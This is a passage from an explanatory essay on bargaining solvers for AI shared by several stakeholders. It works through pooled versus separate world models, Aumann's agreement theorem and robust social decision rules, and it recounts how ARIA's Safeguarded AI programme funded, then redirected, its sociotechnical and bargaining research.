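But the states can agree that a policy is safe without agreeing on one forecast. Suppose the limit on the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, and the upstream model estimates 0.5 in 10,000 while the downstream model estimates 3 in 10,000. An average that gives the upstream model 90% of the weight is 0.75 in 10,000, so the policy passes even though the downstream state thinks the risk is three times the limit. Requiring the policy to pass under both models would block it.

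This test is also easy to run, because a policy that passes in both models passes under every mixture of them. The expected harm under any average of the two models is the same average of the two expected harms. Worst-case reasoning works well here because the aim is to exclude danger, while in the garden example it eliminated a benefit that both people wanted. A designer could therefore use everyone's models to decide which policies are safe enough, and then use each principal's own model to bargain over the rest.

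Pooling becomes more complicated when the states disagree about more than one thing. Suppose disaster requires both a drought and a pump failure, and both states treat these as independent. The upstream state puts drought at 10% and pump failure at 40%, and the downstream state reverses these figures. Each therefore puts the chance of disaster at 4%. If the pooled set contains only the two complete models and their mixtures, its worst case is also 4%. If it also allows one state's drought estimate to be combined with the other's pump estimate, the worst case rises to 40% × 40% = 16%.

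For a safety test, 16% may well be the right figure, since each state could be right about the danger it takes more seriously. But ten disputed questions with two possible answers each produce 1,024 combinations, and the more extreme ones may leave no policy that passes the test.

### Power over the shared model

A stakeholder that controls a shared forecast can influence policy. Suppose a reservoir would lower the upstream state's utility by 2 and spare the downstream state a loss of 10 in a drought. A solver that adds up utilities will choose to build the reservoir if the forecast chance of drought is above 20%. The upstream state then has a reason to press the modellers for 19%, and the downstream state for 21%. Whichever state gets its way faces no penalty if the forecast is wrong.

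Ammann expects people to shift their attention to such inputs as AI systems take over the search for proofs, because trust then depends on "the specs and surrounding assumptions". If nobody can find an error in the proof, a state that dislikes the result will look for an assumption to change.

If the solver uses each state's own forecast, the upstream state can't make the reservoir look less valuable to its neighbour by disputing the chance of drought. But the downstream state can still exaggerate that chance. If both states think drought is 15% likely but the downstream state reports 40%, its expected saving appears to be 4 instead of 1.5, which is enough to get the reservoir.

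A Pareto-optimal policy makes that exaggeration risky. In a year without drought, the downstream state's priority weight falls by about 29% relative to its neighbour's, because it gave that outcome a probability of 60% and its neighbour gave it 85%. Based on its private estimate, the downstream state should expect this loss in most years. The penalty won't stop every lie, as Alice's profitable lie about the colour of the cake shows, but under a shared model there would be no such penalty.

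### The cost of several models

Building a separate model for each stakeholder takes more work than building one shared model, and even one is difficult. According to ARIA's *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024), existing languages for "digital twins" (software copies of real systems) could not adequately express or version-control probabilistic models of those systems. They were even further from supporting proofs about an AI that controls those systems.

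However, two states could share the physics of rivers and keep separate branches for the parts they dispute. Ammann wants the programme's software to support branching and merging directly, and to identify the constraint that two conflicting edits violate. Sharing the physics would save modelling work, but training would still have to evaluate each policy in both models, and a shared observation would need a probability in each model before the AI could update the priority weights.

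Auditing would also be harder if a state wanted to keep part of its model secret. Dalrymple suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for verifying a result without seeing the private information behind it, might let parties who distrust each other verify that an AI meets a specification. He describes the computational overhead as substantial but falling. The upstream state could perhaps prove that a policy was safe according to its secret survey of an aquifer. The downstream state could then verify the calculation, but would not know whether the survey was accurate.

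### Whether better information would end the disagreement

If well-informed principals would all believe the same things, separate models would be a temporary convenience. Yudkowsky's extrapolation and, to a lesser degree, Dalrymple's idea of a good strategy both depend on what better-informed people would want. The most relevant result is Aumann's theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that people who start with the same prior must agree once their current probabilities are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence.

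To prove this, let K be everything that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. Alice's evidence would let her tell apart various situations consistent with K. Her probability for red is q in all of them, because otherwise Bob could not be sure what it was. Under her prior, the probability of red given K is an average of her probabilities in those situations, so it is also q. By the same reasoning, the probability of red given K under Bob's prior is r, his own probability for red. If they share a prior, these are the same probability, so q equals r.

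Aumann illustrates this with a coin for which every bias is equally likely at first. Two people each toss it once. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

If each person had seen four tosses, with three heads for one and three tails for the other, their probabilities would also be 2/3 and 1/3. So if neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, neither can infer the other's evidence from the probability alone. They may then still disagree after a single exchange, but the theorem implies that they will reach the same probability if they keep exchanging revised ones.

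Two people can keep disagreeing even when each knows the other's current figure. In a case adapted from another of Aumann's examples, a river has four equally likely conditions, and a drought follows the first and fourth. The upstream state's instruments show only whether the condition is one of the first two or one of the last two. The downstream state's show only whether it is the fourth. If the true condition is the first, the upstream state puts the probability of drought at 1/2 and the downstream state puts it at 1/3, and each can work out the other's figure. But the downstream state can't rule out the third condition, in which the upstream state would not know the downstream figure. The figures therefore aren't common knowledge, and the disagreement can last.

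Aumann's condition also requires trust. Two people who tell each other their probabilities make them common knowledge only if each believes the other. Principals who can gain by misreporting their forecasts may not meet this condition.

Aumann uses "prior" to mean what someone believed before receiving any private information, whereas Critch and Russell, in their work on jointly owned AI, use it to mean what a principal still believes when the AI starts, after hearing the other principals' views. These later beliefs are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem, principals who reason perfectly can hold different ones only if their original priors differed. If Alice and Bob had the same original prior, the gap between 90% and 10% would mean that at least one of them had evidence the other lacked, and they should share their evidence before they bet.

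Whether real people share a prior is disputed. Harsanyi thought rational people do. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), describe common priors as the condition that people "would believe the same thing given the same information". Aumann thought his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. But he did not consider this conclusive, because they may suspect each other of systematic bias or ignoring unpleasant facts.

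If priors differ, more information narrows the gap but may not close it. Suppose Alice's odds that the cake is red are 9 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 9, and both see evidence that is nine times as likely if the cake is red. Alice's odds rise to 81 to 1 and Bob's become even, so she is about 99% sure it is red and he is 50% sure. If the evidence were instead a thousand times as likely if the cake is red, Bob would also be about 99% sure.

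Bob would stop accepting the cake bet well before the two of them agreed about the colour. He accepts it only if he is at least two-thirds sure of green, and evidence that favours red by more than 4.5 to 1 would make him less sure than that. They might still want a smaller bet if the robot could divide the cake more finely.

Idealisation should therefore remove most disputes about rivers, because rivers produce new measurements every day. It would remove fewer disputes about what happens when states race to build superintelligent AI, because nobody has records of earlier races. A more ambitious idealisation could change people's priors as well as their information, but somebody would have to choose the new priors, and that person would have the same power as someone who controlled a shared model.

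### Robust social decisions

Some intermediate designs let a planner use a range of probabilities drawn from everyone's views. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, imagine a European climate policy decision in which the French government puts the chance of warming by at least 4°C between 10% and 50%, and the British government puts it between 40% and 60%. As with the two states' ranges for drought, a planner that respects unanimity can use only the overlap, 40% to 50%. If the French range were 10% to 30%, the ranges would not overlap, and the planner would have to ignore one of the governments.

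Danan and colleagues also prove a result for a weaker requirement, under which the planner must respect unanimity only when everyone has the same tastes about all the options' possible outcomes. The planner can then use any set of probabilities between 10% and 60%, and this stays true for the narrower French range.

Such a planner still needs a rule for options that look good under some probabilities and bad under others. Danan and colleagues describe these rules by their degree of caution, α, from 0 to 1:

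value of a policy = α × its lowest expected utility + (1 − α) × its highest expected utility

Suppose a sea wall would bring both governments a combined benefit of 10 if warming reaches 4°C, and a combined loss of 4 if it doesn't. Over the full range of probabilities for 4°C warming, from 10% to 60%, the wall's expected value runs from −2.6 to 4.4. The planner builds it if α is below about 0.63. A planner that looks only at the worst case, as Dalrymple's does, has an α of 1 and would not build it. Over the overlap from 40% to 50%, the expected value runs from 1.6 to 3, so a planner would build the wall whatever its α.

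This approach works much better for the sea wall than for the cake. Alice's 90% and Bob's 10% do not overlap, so the stricter requirement would make the planner ignore one of them. The weaker requirement doesn't protect the bet, because Alice and Bob want opposite outcomes. The planner also adds up their utilities before applying any caution, so the split wins under every probability, whatever the value of α.

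Each requirement also gives principals a different reason to misreport. Under the stricter one, a principal who reports a single exact forecast can set the figure the planner uses. If the downstream state honestly reports a 10% to 40% chance of drought and the upstream state claims to be certain that the chance is 12%, the planner has to use 12%. Danan and colleagues acknowledge that someone with such an exact belief imposes a "certitude" on society. If the planner instead judges policies by the worst case in the full range, a single alarming forecast can block a policy.

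Related proposals differ mainly in how they reach a decision. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) points out that the belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues, which leaves many policies unranked, is a special case of this framework. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, society turns its members' disagreement into a set of probabilities and ranks policies by their worst case. This always produces a decision, but a planner that averages Alice's and Bob's utilities first would still split the cake.

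### Shared science with private forecasts

Principals could instead share most of a model and keep their own probabilities for a short list of disputed questions. In the river example, both states would use the same hydrological model, which would specify how much water the pumps remove and what the gauges should show in each kind of climate. Each state would keep its own probability for each kind of climate.

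This greatly limits how far control can shift. Suppose the two states disagree only about whether the river basin has entered a decades-long dry spell. The upstream state thinks this is 10% likely, and the downstream state 40%. If the gauges eventually prove that the dry spell is real, the downstream state's relative priority weight will have risen by a factor of 40/10 = 4. If they prove that it isn't, the upstream state's relative weight will have risen by a factor of 90/60 = 1.5.

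No sequence of readings can move the weights further in either direction, because the states agree on how likely each reading is in a dry spell and outside one. In the earlier example, the states held different fixed forecasts for every daily reading, and the odds reached about 24,000 to 1 after 500 days. Agreeing on these likelihoods also stops the AI from settling bets the states never meant to make about sensors nobody cares about.

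The limit holds only if the dispute is about one lasting fact. If the states disagreed each year about that year's rain, the factors would multiply and could again become very large. Somebody would also have to decide which questions went on the list. A state that could get its neighbour's doubts classified as bad science would regain much of the power that comes with a single shared model.

To avoid this difficulty in his early demonstrations, Dalrymple looked for problems that have a solid informal scientific consensus but are hard because they involve many interacting parts, such as balancing an electricity grid. The principals lose little by sharing a model there, since they have few serious disagreements to bet on. Success on a grid would therefore provide little evidence about how to handle a dispute over the risks of superintelligence.

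Gaia Network, the 2023 follow-up to Dalrymple's architecture, goes further towards separate models. Its designers compare it to the web, where anyone can publish a page, and contrast it with Wikipedia, where editors try to maintain one account of each subject. Stakeholders would host their own models of what they know best. Several models of the same farm or river could coexist, and users would choose whichever predicted best for them.

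Accuracy would bring a model more users, and perhaps payment, but would not by itself give the model's owner more say over goals. This avoids the long-run loss of control that follows from the Pareto-optimal theorem, but gives up some bets that the principals would want. The proposal does not specify how a bargaining solver should treat two stakeholders who have chosen different models, so it leaves open whether to pool their judgments or keep them separate.

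The designers tested part of the idea in 2023 with software for farming and conservation projects in Colombia. Each copy modelled one piece of land, predicted its future condition and shared what it had learned with the others. The designers had not fully built the parts that would decide which models to trust and how to pay for them, which matter most when stakeholders have reason to mislead each other. Predictions about land can also be checked regularly, so a poor model gradually loses credibility. Competition between models helps much less when a prediction can be tested only once, such as whether the winner of an AI race would survive it.

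## What the Safeguarded AI programme funded and dropped

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, launched Safeguarded AI to try out parts of Dalrymple's architecture, with £59 million and Dalrymple as director. The programme was less ambitious than the 2022 draft, which sought a single policy to carry the world through a dangerous period. It would build tools for making AI safe in particular jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid. A "gatekeeper" AI would use a formal world model to check that the system doing the job stayed within agreed limits on risk.

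### Bargaining in the first thesis

Version 1.1 of Dalrymple's thesis for the programme kept the world model, the formal requirements, the proofs and the time limits. Bargaining became one task of Technical Area 1.4, a small group for "sociotechnical integration". The group would help stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risks, suggest "quantitative bargaining solutions" for training AI with several objectives, and work out how to decide whether to deploy a system.

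The plan had no solver that would turn utilities into a policy. Dalrymple did not specify a bargaining rule, a disagreement point or who the principals would be. The gatekeeper would start from requirements that people had already agreed on. Dalrymple saw a substantial risk in this, because a method for making AI obey arbitrary requirements works just as well when the requirements ignore some of the people affected. He included the sociotechnical work to reduce that risk. He also wanted a diverse board to control what the organisation training the AI released. The board's only mission would be to ensure that the expected benefits to humanity substantially exceeded the risks.

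His argument against racing remained almost unchanged. In a simplified model of the race, he assumed that developers expected the safe route to take 30 years of research and to earn only 3% of the profits of unconstrained AI during that time. Under those assumptions, no developer wants to cooperate. He hoped a successful programme would change their expectations to 13 years and 6%. The situation would then resemble a stag hunt, in which each hunter does best by helping to catch the stag if the others help too. Cooperation would be a Nash equilibrium, meaning no developer could gain by abandoning it alone.

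This differs from the Nash bargaining solution. An equilibrium can show that an agreement would hold, but many agreements may pass that test. In the main example, A and B both prefer each of X, Y and Z to no deal, so they could cooperate on any of the three. The thesis has no method for choosing among such agreements.

### The call for proposals

ARIA opened Technical Area 1.4 to applicants on 15 October 2024. It offered £3.4 million, about 6% of the programme's budget, to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. It planned to later spend another £1 million studying how the finished systems affected society.

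ARIA's call listed five kinds of open problem, including "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders' "irreconcilable differences". Researchers might, for example, combine requirements about what an AI must achieve and avoid into one function that scores whole trajectories. They might also explore the Pareto-optimal policies and find the one that a bargaining rule selects, without too many rounds of training. The second suggestion is close to the 2022 solver.

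However, applicants could propose "social choice mechanisms" instead. Social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways of combining people's preferences, had been part of the plan from the start. In *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, a message to a mailing list for social choice researchers, Heitzig (2024) reported that the programme named the theory as part of its methodology. Dalrymple had also told Heitzig that he was interested in working with these researchers.

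### The six teams

ARIA funded the maximum number of teams.

| Subject of the project | Leaders |
|---|---|
| AI that follows the law | Cullen O'Keefe (Institute for Law & AI) |
| Building a research field around formal models of society | Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe (Meaning Alignment Institute) |
| Using AI to help govern organisations that develop advanced AI | Alex Petropoulos (Centre for Future Generations) |
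| Checking that AI is safe without exposing private information | Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe (University of Birmingham), Yang Zhang (CISPA Helmholtz Center) |
| Combining people's preferences about AI safety | Markus Brill (University of Warwick) |
| Deliberation about requirements for AI | Aviv Ovadya (AI & Democracy Foundation) |

No project has "bargaining" in its title. Ovadya's project is explicitly about deliberation. Brill's comes closest to bargaining, because his team, which includes Heitzig, studies how to combine conflicting views about acceptable risks. ARIA gave the world model far more attention. It lists 22 theory projects on the mathematics of models, requirements and proofs, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesian theory influenced the 2022 draft.

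### Lotteries that everyone accepts

The work from Brill's team that is most like a bargaining solver is *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026). It is about a simpler problem, finding a lottery between options that meets every stakeholder's minimum standard. Paul Goldberg is a member of the team.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum standard | Value of the lottery |
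|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Every option falls below somebody's minimum, but a lottery with a 25% chance of option 1, 60% of option 2 and 15% of option 3 satisfies everyone. A company might get a similar result by sending most requests to a capable but riskier model and the rest to a safer one.

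The algorithm has no access to the stakeholders' utilities or minimum standards. It proposes lotteries, and each stakeholder answers yes or no. When someone refuses, the algorithm finds that person's limits by mixing an option they accept with one they reject and locating the point where their answer changes. For instance, the first stakeholder accepts a mixture of options 1 and 3 if option 1 has at least a 50% chance. The algorithm needs one fewer of these turning points than there are options. It then proposes a lottery that meets all the limits found so far. If no such lottery exists, searching longer won't help, and the designers need better options.

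Stakeholders therefore don't have to put numbers on their preferences, which avoids much of the difficulty of eliciting utilities. They can also disagree about the facts, because each judges the proposals by their own beliefs. Ana and Ben could both accept a robot that follows the weather despite their different forecasts, and both gentlemen would accept the duel for the same reason.

As a bargaining method, the algorithm stops too early. If A's minimum is the 2 it expects without a deal, and B's is the 1 it expects, then X, Y, Z and every lottery between them are acceptable. The algorithm could stop at X, which gives A 12 and B only 2. The query model also assumes honest answers. B could claim a minimum of 5.5 to rule out every mixture of X and Y with more than a one-in-eight chance of X.

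Two more papers, *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) and *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), acknowledge funding from the same project. Both concern lotteries that violate stakeholders' standards as little as possible, which would matter when no lottery can satisfy everyone.

### Vetoes for minorities

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), also from Brill's project, studies which options a society should consent to. Each person ranks the options and says which are acceptable. An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it is disproportionately bad for a minority, or because a clearly better one exists.

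Their preferred way to protect minorities while requiring majority support is the "approval-weighted veto core". A group whose members all reject an option can block it if

size of the group / number of people who accept the option > 1 − share of options that everyone in the group prefers to it

Suppose 80 of 100 people accept a policy and the other 20 reject it. The left side is 20/80, or 25%. The 20 opponents can block the policy if they all prefer at least eight of the ten available policies to it.

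Dong and colleagues tested several rules on 319 sets of AI-generated answers to ethical questions. In 50 of the sets, majority approval alone let through at least one answer that a minority should have been able to block. In 52 sets, a rule that protected minorities but did not require majority support let through an answer that fewer than half of the people accepted. The approval-weighted rule avoided both problems.

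Under this rule, a group's power depends on its size and on how strongly its members agree, not on what they could get without a deal. That is attractive for a large public but much less useful for two states, because either could block any policy it found unacceptable, apart from its own favourite. The rule also leaves the final choice among the surviving policies to a later stage. Like Choo and colleagues, Dong and colleagues do not maximise a product of gains, so a designer would still need something like Nash's rule to make that choice.

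### The change of course in November 2025

While these teams were working, Dalrymple cancelled the programme's machine-learning area. ARIA had intended to give £18 million, almost a third of the whole budget, to one non-profit for this work, and had paid for up to five teams to prepare full proposals.

Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon be available without ARIA's funding. He had already thought that all the proposals would probably fail, and when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, he quickly agreed.

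The money went to a broader toolkit for checking software, hardware and systems made up of many AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He did not discuss bargaining in the interview, the latest statement of his views considered here.

The cancellation also removed much of the programme's need for a bargaining solver, because the solver would have compared policies trained by the machine-learning area. ARIA had expected theories from Technical Area 1.4 to become training problems for the AI that checked safety. The sociotechnical teams kept their contracts, but the programme no longer had that way to put their mathematics into a working AI.

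### Ammann's thesis

Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, succeeded him as director. According to ARIA, work on the toolkit continued unchanged, but cybersecurity replaced physical systems as the main application. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. One reason was that developers had made high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA had hoped they might not do.

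In version 2.0 of the thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme also changed course because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It would now concentrate on making society more resilient. This is a large departure from the stag hunt, which required rival developers to take the safe route together, because secure software is useful even if they never agree.

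Ammann still lists the bargaining problem under Technical Area 1.4. She wants people to deliberate over which risks are acceptable, and she wants "quantitative bargaining solutions" that work with incomplete information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk. This is a sensible addition, since complete utility functions are hard to obtain. She hopes the resulting requirements will be close to what the affected publics "would endorse on reflection". But she reports that the tooling area, which includes this work, is fully funded, so the new wording did not come with a new call for bargaining research. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

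ARIA is spending the new money, £22 million, on eight cybersecurity projects. That is more than six times what it offered for the first phase of Technical Area 1.4. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. They may show that AI can prove useful things about real software, but they are a poor test of bargaining because most legitimate users of a firewall want roughly the same thing from it.

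### A prototype for two players

The most concrete plan for a bargaining solver predates the ARIA programme and comes from the 2023 roadmap of the AI Objectives Institute, an organisation that wants public input to shape AI. Turan and colleagues planned a small, open-source version of the architecture for decisions such as dividing a budget. A language model would turn a written description of the decision into a formal set of options. Participants would say which features of the result mattered to them, and the software would suggest a way to measure each one. For fairness, it might suggest the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Participants would then give each feature a weight.

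Automated Nash bargaining would turn these preferences into a decision. Dalrymple had already written code for two players, with the random dictator policy as the disagreement point. Turan and colleagues also described a method in which a program first lists all the Pareto-optimal options, or a representative sample of them, and then looks for the probabilities that maximise the product of the players' gains.

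In the main example, the list is X, Y and Z, and the random dictator policy is worth 7.5 to A and 5.5 to B. The second stage assigns a probability of 11.25% to X, 88.75% to Y and zero to Z.

Turan and colleagues wanted to extend the code to more players, which they considered a well-scoped technical problem. Once a program has the list of options and everyone's utilities, the calculation is fairly easy even for many players. Maximising the product of the players' gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, which has no misleading local peaks. Producing the list and the utilities is harder, especially when the options are policies for a powerful AI.

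No working version of the solver from the 2022 draft appears to be public. Turan and colleagues reported no results from the two-player code, and ARIA's programme page listed no bargaining software as of November 2026. Rethink Priorities' tool for donors includes Nash bargaining, but it divides charitable budgets between moral outlooks and does not choose policies for an AI.
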